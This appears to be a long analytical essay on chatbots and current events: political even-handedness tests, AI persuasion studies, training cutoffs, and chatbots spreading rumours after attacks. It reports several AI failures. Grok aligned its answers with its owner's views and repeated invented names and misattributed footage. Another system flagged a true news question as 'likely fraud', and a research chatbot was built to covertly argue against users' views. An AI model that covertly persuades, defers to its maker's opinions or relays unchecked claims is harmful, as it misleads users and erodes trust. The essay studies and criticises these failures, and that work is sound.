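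Neither company requires balance everywhere. A business that builds a debate-practice app on Claude can switch off balanced answers. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does not want outside developers' customisation to introduce biases that would stop users forming informed opinions. The same model could therefore give a balanced account of school closures in ChatGPT and a one-sided account in a campaign group's app.

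xAI's instructions changed several times in the summer of 2025. According to PolitiFact, xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. An outbreak of hate speech from the chatbot followed. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes another problem from that month. When a user asked about US immigration policy, Grok's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's views on the subject. It ran no such search when asked for the best type of mango. Nothing in its published instructions told it to consult Musk.

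Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok, when asked "What do you think?", reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Because xAI had made it, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. To fix this, xAI told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and to provide its "own reasoned perspective" when asked about such preferences (Willison, 2025). A copy of the revised instructions, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also calls for empirical evidence, rather than anecdotes, behind any politically incorrect claim.

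Supporters of chatbot opinions can cite this episode as a case where denying bias did not prevent it, since Grok started from the idea that it had no opinion and ended up using its owner's. But xAI's remedy does not make Grok independent of the company. Even if Grok stops looking up Musk's views, it can still reflect the views of the people at xAI who train it and write its instructions. The instruction to distrust the media's viewpoints is also risky in a new crisis, because the same outlets supply most of the checked facts and a model may not separate a reporter's opinions from the facts in the report.

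### Tests of political even-handedness

The best-known tests of whether chatbots follow such rules come from the companies that make them. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its model's neutrality in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke" AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%.

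A Plushcap summary calls the method "paired prompts", in which the tester asks about a contentious topic from opposing political perspectives. On the pandemic, one prompt might ask for an essay defending school closures and the other for an essay attacking them. A model that wrote three confident paragraphs for one side and one hesitant paragraph for the other would do badly. The test also measured whether the model acknowledged opposing perspectives and how often it refused.

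Anthropic ranked a competitor's model first, which is evidence against its having rigged the results. But a Claude model did the main grading, including of Claude's own answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The two models' grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. The two models evidently graded polite evasion differently, which matters a great deal in a crisis, when evasion is common.

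*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes a different test from October 2025, for which OpenAI wrote about 500 questions based on US party platforms and prominent cultural issues. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged conservative to neutral to emotionally charged liberal. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier models and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. At a billion responses a day, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 responses with such signs daily.

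Charged questions work well for testing crisis conversations because people who ask about a disaster or a killing are often angry. But a test based on party platforms covers disputes in which the sides have already formed, and in the first weeks of an epidemic nobody knows which questions will divide the parties.

Equal treatment can also be a mistake. A chatbot should put equal effort into essays for and against school closures, but it should not argue equally well that a virus is real and that it is a hoax. A high score also doesn't show whether a model favours one side, because it could write excellent essays for both and still pick the same side whenever a user asked it to choose.

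### How far chatbots can change minds

Even a slight bias would matter if chatbots were persuasive, and they can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

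The human persuaders included champion debaters who had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject. The AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

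The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. An AI restricted to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, more so than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Suzgun and colleagues note that accuracy becomes important to civic life if the same system both persuades people and is a main source of their news.

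Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political subject with a stranger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for the next eight weeks:

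- The covert group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The control group had an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation at the end in which another chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument had a small but statistically significant effect.

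The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade people about basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, it mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants who gave it more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded.

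The gap between 1 and 21 points partly reflects timing, because participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards. If the conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall from 21 points to about three within a year. That estimate is rough, since the studies used different issues and scales.

People in the covert group also rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is some of the best independent evidence from 2026 on political bias in everyday use, because it comes from academics and ordinary users instead of the companies. It suggests that a company that quietly slanted its chatbot would gain little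 influence and lose some goodwill.

### What the persuasion results imply for a crisis

The covert experiment may understate the risk in a crisis, when users raise the subject themselves. A chatbot has an opening to discuss basic income only when a conversation turns to money, but during a lockdown almost any conversation could lead to the lockdown. But even in dramatic times, people use chatbots mostly for other things. Only 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform in the summer of 2026 concerned the war in Iran, and 0.04% concerned abortion.

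Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects. Long-running crises are usually polarised, but at the start of a new one most people have not yet decided what they think about closing schools or banning visits to care homes. A slanted chatbot might therefore have more influence in the first weeks than a year later.

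Both studies tested systems instructed to change people's minds, not a chatbot that gives a short opinion when a user asks for one. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented social media more positively to some participants and gave others a balanced account of the advantages and disadvantages. The first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media, about half the effect of the open argument about basic income. Three weeks later, a difference of 0.10 remained.

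Designers who worry about influence should therefore pay more attention to which facts a chatbot selects than to whether it says "I think". A chatbot might say in one sentence that the schools stayed shut too long, and the user could easily disagree. Another might express no opinion but list 30 harms of closing the schools and no benefits. The persuasion experiments suggest that the list would change more minds. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as forms of steering, but a list of true statements is much harder to police than a stated opinion.

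### Was closing the schools right?

"Was closing the schools right?" is much easier to answer once the chatbot separates its parts. The question is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the first closures of March 2020 or to schools that were still teaching remotely a year later, and "right" could mean right on the evidence available then or right in hindsight.

For the United States, the parts look like this:

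- Settled facts: nearly all schools closed in the spring of 2020. National tests in 2022 found lower average scores in mathematics and reading than before the pandemic. Children were far less likely than older adults to die of COVID-19, but they could catch it and pass it on.
- Disputed evidence: researchers disagree about how much the closures slowed the virus, given that people were changing their behaviour in other ways too. They also disagree about how much of the fall in test scores came from closed buildings and how much from illness, bereavement and lost family income.
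- Value judgements: people differ over how much schooling children should give up to protect teachers and grandparents, and over whether a government should act before it has good evidence.

A chatbot could then answer: "Most American schools closed in March 2020, when little was known about the virus and hospitals feared they would run out of beds. Children were at low risk, but they could infect others. Researchers still disagree about how many infections the closures prevented. Test scores fell, and the closures probably explain part of that. People who defend the closures mainly emphasize protecting vulnerable adults during a dangerous and uncertain time, while critics mainly emphasize the harm to children, especially where schools stayed shut into 2021. Are you thinking of the first closures or the later ones?"

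This answer states several things plainly, including that the closures probably harmed learning, which their defenders might prefer to leave out, and that children could spread the virus, which critics might prefer to leave out. The answer also gives the user something to respond to, which partly addresses the complaint that neutral conversation is lifeless.

The user may reply, "But what do you think?" OpenAI gives two examples of how a chatbot can respond. Asked whether it believes in affirmative action, the chatbot may say it has no opinions and offer to present various perspectives, or it may call the topic complex, summarise both sides and ask for the user's view. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it can flip an imaginary coin. The coin flip makes clear that the choice means nothing, but it would be cruel to respond this way to someone whose mother caught the virus at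 the school where she taught.

A conditional answer is more useful: "I don't take a side on this, but I can show you where each view leads. If you think a government should accept almost any downside while it knows little about a new danger, the first school closures were right. If you think it should have to show a clear benefit before keeping children out of school, the later ones are hard to defend." This gives the user some of the help an opinion would, because it shows which beliefs lead to which verdict, but the user still makes the choice.

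The sorting also depends on the date. In April 2020 the test scores that later measured the harm to learning did not exist, so the harm was a reasonable prediction and not a settled fact. A chatbot that still gave the 2020 answer in 2026 would be out of date, but it would be unfair to judge the officials of 2020 by what was learned later.

However, the way a chatbot sorts the parts can itself favor one side. Some people consider it settled that closures saved many lives, others that they saved almost none, and both groups will object if the chatbot calls the question disputed. The choice of values can also be slanted, for instance by mentioning grandparents but not disabled children who lost their therapy or parents who had to leave their jobs. The chatbot can reduce this problem by explaining why it treats a claim as settled or disputed, and by adding any missing consideration the user points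 out.

### False balance and callous neutrality

Critics of neutrality object that it can make a weak position look as strong as a good one. If 50 studies support one conclusion and two support another, giving each conclusion a paragraph misrepresents the evidence. After a shooting, a chatbot would mislead users and insult those killed if it set out the arguments for and against the claim that actors had staged the attack.

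OpenAI tries to prevent this by asking its model to give the strongest arguments for each position, but to allocate space according to how widely people accept the position and how well the evidence supports it. It also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. The rule works well when acceptance and evidence agree, but they can conflict, as with a popular rumour. On factual matters, a chatbot should then follow the evidence, because following public acceptance would give the rumour far too much room.

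Moral questions are harder because counting studies can't settle them. A chatbot can say without hedging that murdering worshippers is wrong, and almost nobody will accuse it of bias. It can then describe the disagreement over what the government should do about guns or extremism. The exception for fundamental human rights covers both "Is genocide justified?" and "Was this massacre wrong?" It helps much less with "Is this war a genocide?", where the two sides agree that genocide is wrong but disagree about whether the word applies. For that question, the chatbot has to explain the legal definition, report what courts and investigators have found, and identify the points still in dispute.

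OpenAI acknowledges that its approach may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong. It also objects to refusing to discuss a polarising event, which it says "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That is a reasonable criticism of the blanket refusals of 2024, but not of briefly declining to name a suspect.

A neutral answer can also be accurate but callous. Suppose a user writes, "They wouldn't let me see my dad in the care home before he died. Was that right?" A balanced summary of the arguments for visiting restrictions would treat the death as a debating topic. A chatbot that simply agreed the rule was wicked would be taking a side because the user was unhappy, a weakness that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm.

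A better reply would be: "I'm so sorry. Not being able to say goodbye to your father is terrible, whatever the reason for the rule. People still disagree about those restrictions, including some who supported them at the time. I can explain why care homes introduced them and what critics say, or you can tell me about him." The chatbot can express sympathy for the loss without judging the rule. If the user asks again whether the rule was right, the chatbot should answer more fully, including both the harm that isolation did to residents and the evidence that visitors could bring in the virus.

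## The 2020 sports shutdown and the problem of noticing outdated knowledge

Some part of the system must detect that an event may have happened before a chatbot can refuse to discuss it, look it up or respond to it tactfully. An employee has to write a block on the subject, and a live search starts when the model or the software around it detects that the training text may not be enough. If a user's message looks ordinary, neither happens, and the chatbot answers as it would have the week before.

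When the NBA suspended its season on 11 March 2020, the Alexa Prize bots were in the last week of their quarterfinals, and their scripts were written as if teams were playing.

### Emora and the missing basketball results

*Emora* describes a component for the four sports its users talked about most: basketball, football, soccer and baseball. It used a regularly updated database of recent games and of player and team statistics, scraped from the website Sports Reference. Scripts used this data to bring up an interesting NBA game or trade opinions on how a player had performed. Other scripts described the bot's invented life, including its own style of basketball and its trips to live games. The developers also wrote material on current events, namely the NBA shutdown and the death of Kobe Bryant.

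The paper does not report how the bot behaved before the shutdown material was ready, but the design suggests what would have happened if, to take an invented example, a user had asked on 16 March, "Did you see the game last night?"

1. The word "game" matches the sports topic, and the sports component takes over.
2. The component looks up the most recent NBA game in the database.
3. The database returns Dallas's win over Denver on 11 March, because it contains nothing later.
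4. A template fills in the names: "I loved that Dallas game! What did you think of Luka Dončić?"
5. The user says there was no game because the league has shut down. No rule covers a shutdown, so the bot gives a default reply and moves on, perhaps to how much it enjoys going to live games.

Every entry in the database is true, but it is a mistake to assume that the latest game on record was played last night. That assumption had been safe for most of the season. The database has no entry for a game that nobody played, and missing results look the same whether the league has shut down, the season has ended or the software that copies the results has broken. More frequent updates would not help, because there are no new results to add.

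Emora also had a news component, which searched articles from sources including The Washington Post, The New York Times and Reuters. Those outlets almost certainly covered the suspension within hours, but the sports component relied on its own database and scripts. The bot could therefore have read out a headline about the shutdown and then discussed last night's game a few turns later.

The bot would have kept making this mistake until a person wrote a new line, and that line would have become outdated too. "The NBA has stopped playing," for example, became false on 30 July 2020, when games resumed. The scripts about going to live games were still wrong then, because the league played without crowds.

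A designer could have the software detect missing results by comparing the scores it receives with the fixture list. If the list shows games on 12 March and no scores have arrived by the next morning, something is wrong. The check won't show whether a pandemic stopped the games or the program that copies the scores broke, but the bot can switch to a safer line: "The last game I know about was on 11 March. Have they played since?" The statement is true in either case, and the question invites the user to supply the missing news.

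### Travel, cinemas and weekend plans

For much of the small talk that the lockdowns made outdated, chatbots had no equivalent of a sports fixture list to check. Emora's travel component picked a city from a fixed list and, if the user had never been there, suggested plans for a trip. Its film component kept separate indexes for films in cinemas and older films, and updated them every night. A nightly update can keep the list of releases current without showing that the cinemas have closed.

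Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal asked questions such as "Do you have any plans for the weekend?" and "Where's a place you would love to visit?" Neither question makes a claim, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but both can be tactless to someone who has just cancelled a honeymoon. In one of the team's sample conversations, the user plans to spend the day with friends, and the bot says that sounds great and asks what they will do together. In April 2020, the same reply could have encouraged a visit that broke local rules.

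Paranjape and colleagues learned of the change from their users. As the pandemic progressed, people asked to talk about it more and showed more interest in home life than in outside activities. The bot could already discuss food, family, living situations and emotions, which still suited people stuck indoors.

Asking about plans was not always a mistake. Emora had a temporary opening that asked about the user's plans for Easter, which fell on 12 April 2020, when most Americans were under orders to stay at home. Ratings rose around that time. As with the COVID-19 opening, other changes to the bot may explain the rise, but there is no sign that the question offended many people. "Are you doing anything for Easter this year?" is easy to answer with "no", whereas "Where are you going for Easter?" assumes a trip.

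Records of past conversations can also mislead designers. Emora's team spent a month collecting users' answers about their daily activities, then wrote replies for the most common ones, including work, school and errands. That works when users' routines stay much the same from month to month. If the month had ended in early March 2020, the team would have written replies about routines that many users were about to lose.

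### How language models place the present

For a language model, the end of the training text corresponds to the last recorded game. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June. The model was therefore about five months out of date at release, and the gap kept growing while people used it.

The model also has no clock. Unless someone supplies the date, it has to infer one from its training text. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the result in two ways. The direct method was to ask the model for the current year. The indirect method used grammar. The researchers gave the model the words "In 2019 there" and compared the probability that the next word would be in the past tense ("was" or "were") with the probability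 of "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this with other years, and defined the model's implied present as the first year *y* for which

p(past tense | *y*) < p(present or future tense | *y*).

Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the year each model treated as the present differed from its training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. In models trained as assistants, both methods gave a year within one year of the cutoff. A model with no other information therefore tends to treat the end of its training text as the present.

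### Denials of real events

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED as saying it used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried the AI search engine Perplexity.

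ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first said that the event had not happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025. That was true but irrelevant, since the question was about January 2026. Claude then searched the web and gave an accurate summary with links. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus says that Google's chatbot also avoided the error.

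WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with old training text. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) considers the failure to search on such a plain question about current events a product defect. Its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blame the decision about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so companies do not run a search for every message. Automated software decides when to search, and the companies do not disclose how.

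One repeat test cannot show why the decision changed, but it does show that the error was avoidable even with the old training text. Perplexity's explanation is more worrying. A spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. If the system flagged the question because it sounded improbable, it was using less computing power on the kind of news that most needs a search.

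A surprising question is also evidence that something has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a particular president having been captured since the cutoff is 1 in 1,000, and that people are 500 times as likely to ask about a capture if it has taken place. The question then raises the odds from 1:999 to 500:999, a probability of about one third. The chatbot should therefore search before accepting or denying the report. Hoaxes prompt questions too, which lowers the factor of 500. But even with a factor of 50, the probability would be about 5%, enough to justify a few seconds of searching.

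Models have also rejected the date itself. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. When Karpathy said it was 2025, it accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it was online. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that it then said it had "a massive case of temporal shock".

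A model can get a fact wrong even when its training text includes it. Willison reports that Anthropic's instructions for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. He attributes this to the model's cutoff and to what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. But Anthropic lists August 2025 as the cutoff for the 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration. A likely explanation is that the training text contained much more from the years when Trump was out of office than from the months after he returned.

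### When search results contradict memory

Early tests such as RealTimeQA in 2022 and FreshQA in 2023 mainly showed that models need current text to answer questions whose answers change. A model can also be given the right text and treat it as false.

The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives several examples from February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War. But in its visible reasoning, it noted that the search results mentioned a second Trump term, and suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered presenting a forecast as current news.

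jefftk found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main cost was wasted time. There is still a danger in the second example. A model that treats the present as fiction may see nothing wrong with inventing part of it.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two studies of this conflict between memory and supplied text whose results seem to disagree. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with a different one, and models kept to the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that supported the new answer, and the models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The quantity of evidence also helps. In another study, models that received 50 to 100 passages relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time. A chatbot is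 therefore more likely to accept a major event that many outlets have covered properly than one that appears in a single short report.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that how changeable a fact was gave the strongest and most consistent sign that supplied text would fail to change a model's answer. Officeholders and sporting record holders change, so supplied text may be least effective on the kinds of facts where models most often need correction.

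Training models to trust the text would create the opposite problem. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which plausible but conflicting text cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. A chatbot so easily swayed would repeat well-written hoaxes. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) concludes that current methods still lean towards either memory or text and cannot adjust the balance from case to case.

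Adjusting the model's internals has not solved the problem either. Some researchers have tried to strengthen or weaken individual attention heads, the small units a model uses to draw on earlier words, because some heads seemed to rely on memory and others on the supplied text. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

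### Giving the date and the cutoff

The easiest remedy is to put today's date in the model's instructions. One of Google's templates for developers, as reproduced on the third-party site Tabbit, includes the instruction "Remember it is 2026 this year" and gives Gemini's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. A model can infer from those two lines that it is missing at least a year of news.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that such a line may have only a shallow effect. They trained a small model to use a stated year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. It repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. The larger Qwen 3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, always repeated the year correctly, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases.

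These figures exaggerate the practical problem, because most of the test years were decades from the cutoff, while a real chatbot usually has to adjust by only a year or two. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from denying a news story. But reports about Gemini 3 suggest that the weakness extends beyond grammar. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking the model to edit nonfiction about recent AI news. The model's instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as part of a fictional scenario.

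Telling the model how to handle the gap is more useful than giving it the date alone. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) supplies the date and a cutoff of the end of June 2026, and tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. Under that rule, "That didn't happen" would become "I can't tell, because this may have happened after my information ends." The user would still not get an answer, but would not be given a false one. The rule has limited reach because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is for some chats with web search off, and updates to it do not apply to software that other developers build on Claude.

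### Listing recent events

A company can also write the missing news into a model's instructions, as Anthropic did with Trump's presidency. It dropped that line for Claude 4.7, which had a newer cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains a longer notice about the company's suspension of two models in June because of US export controls. The notice gives the dates, says the events came after the training cutoff, and tells Claude to confirm them if asked. It also says things may have changed since and tells Claude to search for newer information when it can.

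Emora's line about the NBA would have needed that kind of warning. But somebody has to choose which events to include, and this notice covers one that Anthropic's staff could hardly miss, because it concerned their own products. Willison found the same text in Claude's instructions on 9 August, three months earlier. A list of such notices works for a few large and lasting changes, such as a new president. It could not keep up with every resignation, bankruptcy and cancelled festival, and someone would have to remove each entry later.

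### Searching by default

Searching on every message would have prevented ChatGPT's denial and, as the test of same-day news showed, would make answers about recent events far more accurate. But it would also add cost and delay to millions of requests for recipes and birthday poems. A sensible compromise is to search whenever the answer could have changed since the cutoff, even if the model seems certain, because a model can be just as confident when its knowledge is outdated.

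Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when the supplied text, such as search results, contradicts it. The guide suggests telling the model to treat that text as the only source of truth. Google's example is an imaginary world where crabs do not exist. For live news, the same instruction would make the chatbot repeat any errors in the search results.

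Search also helps little with small talk. During a lockdown, someone might ask "I'm bored, what should I do on Saturday?" without mentioning the lockdown, and a search for weekend activities might return a list from a year-old magazine.

### Monitoring conversations and reviewing scripts

Users often reveal a change before the designers know how it affects the bot. On Stanford's team, one member each week served as "UX officer", reading conversations and telling the others what needed fixing. A dashboard let the team sort conversations by rating, subjects users mentioned and the component that replied. If several users answered a question about weekend plans with "we're not allowed out", anyone reading the conversations would see that the question needed rewriting.

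Nobody can read a representative share of a large chatbot's conversations, so a company would need software to flag subjects that suddenly become common. Such software works when people talk about an event, but it works poorly when they avoid the subject. For example, someone whose trip has fallen through may just end the conversation when the bot suggests Paris. People also ask about hoaxes, so a person or a search still has to establish the facts after a subject is flagged.

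Once the team knows what has changed, it has to find every script that is now outdated, including the many that never mention the virus. This would be easier if writers had labelled each line with its assumptions, such as "schools are open" or "people can travel". The team could then switch off all the lines with a given label and restore them when life returned to normal. Making changes in a hurry is also risky, because Stanford's team found that changes to one part of the bot sometimes damaged another. It therefore typically sent 10% to 50% of users to a new version before releasing it to everyone.

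Developers cannot switch off individual lines in a language model. The nearest equivalent is a general instruction, such as "Many users are under stay-at-home orders, so do not assume they can go out", which the model may apply unevenly. Labels also cover only the assumptions that writers thought to record, and before March 2020 few would have labelled a line "people can leave the house".

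## The first hours after an attack or disaster

A chatbot that correctly decides to search may still search too early. The chatbots that scored well on same-day news were answering questions about events that BBC journalists had already reported. Just after an attack, there may be no confirmed answer to a user's question, and a search may return a rumour instead.

### How a rumour becomes an answer

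People want names and explanations almost at once. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* puts the first reports at 6:45 p.m. local time. By about 8 p.m., one suspect's name was trending in Australian Google searches. People who searched for the suspect on Facebook found another Sydney man with the same name, and his photograph spread as the gunman's.

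Some people turn to chatbots for information in these first hours. Users of Elon Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. There are no comparable figures for private conversations. Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI companies had not disclosed how often people ask chatbots about current events.

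Confirmed reports arrive more slowly than unverified posts because a reporter has to reach the police or check where someone filmed a video. Beaty (2025) notes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* that a viral post can receive half its engagement in under two hours, which is faster than most fact-checking.

A rumour may also match the user's question better than an honest report. If someone asks who stopped a gunman, a careful article may say that police have not named the person, while a false one gives a name, age and job. If the user types the false name, the search engine favours pages that contain it, and at first those pages may all come from people spreading the rumour. Huo cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful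 and reliable ones are scarce.

Accurate reporting can make a fake more convincing, too. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv to be real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok drew on real coverage from outlets including CBS News and CNN. That coverage made such destruction plausible but did not show that the video was genuine.

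The chatbot then combines what it has found into one fluent reply. Search results show whether a claim comes from a national broadcaster or an unfamiliar website, but the reply can hide that difference. This is especially true on X, where Grok's answers never link to a source and rarely name one, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

Finally, users cite chatbots' replies as proof. After the Bondi attack, people who doubted that a bloodied survivor was really hurt shared Grok's false claim that his photograph was "staged" or "fake", as The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* describes an earlier case from July 2024. An X user asked Grok about the odds of a supposed coincidence, then cited "artificial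 intelligence" to call the shooting "an inside job". The post had more than 428,000 views.

### Bondi Beach and the invented hero

During the Bondi attack, a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed tackled one of the gunmen and took his weapon. A fake news site credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who did not exist. The timeline below combines accounts from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and Startup Daily.

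| Sydney time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6:45 p.m. | Al-Ahmed disarms the gunman |
| About 7:45 p.m. | Video of the rescue is circulating on X |
| 9:46 p.m. | The fake article about Crabtree appears on X |
| About 11 p.m. | By now, the television network 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake |
| 12:20 a.m. | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at an Australian think tank, exposes the story on X |
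| 12:25 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree as the hero |
| Over the next hour or so | Grok repeats the name to several users |
| Later that night | Grok wavers between the two names, then calls the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news" |
| 4 a.m. | Grok still sometimes names Crabtree |

The lack of confirmed facts helps explain why the rumour spread, but not Grok's error. Grok first named Crabtree almost an hour and a half after 7News had identified al-Ahmed. According to Information Age, Grok answered correctly when a user asked for the hero's "real name". It switched to Crabtree after a second user gave it the text of the fake article.

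Grok should have treated the user's text as a claim to check. The article's website imitated the name of a real Australian outlet, and Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found that the site's address was registered on the day of the attack. Software can look up a registration date automatically. A new address is a good reason not to take a name from that site alone, though it does not prove that the site is fake.

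Grok also misidentified the video of the rescue as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Silk (2025), in *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, reports that X users attached a note calling that answer misleading. In another reply, Grok said footage from the attack showed a cyclone and corrected itself only after a user challenged it.

These errors probably persuaded fewer people than their number suggests. Startup Daily's writer thinks Grok's false claims did not spread very far, and that most people who asked about Crabtree wanted support for what they already believed. One user posted the false name under a tribute to al-Ahmed, then asked Grok who Crabtree was to get it to contradict the tribute. Grok's answer gave the user what looked like independent confirmation.

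### War footage from Iran and Israel

On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. When users asked Grok about videos of the aftermath, it told some of them that the footage came from a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* reports that Grok also placed photographs of the victims' graves in Jakarta. RTÉ describes another reply that placed the school footage in Kabul in 2021. These false answers supported some X users who were already denying that the deadly strike had happened.

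Grok also endorsed false captions. On 8 March, an account shared a video of a burning building and claimed that it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Grok confirmed the claim, but the video showed a fire at Glasgow's Central Station. In a later reply, Grok misidentified the video again, as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv.

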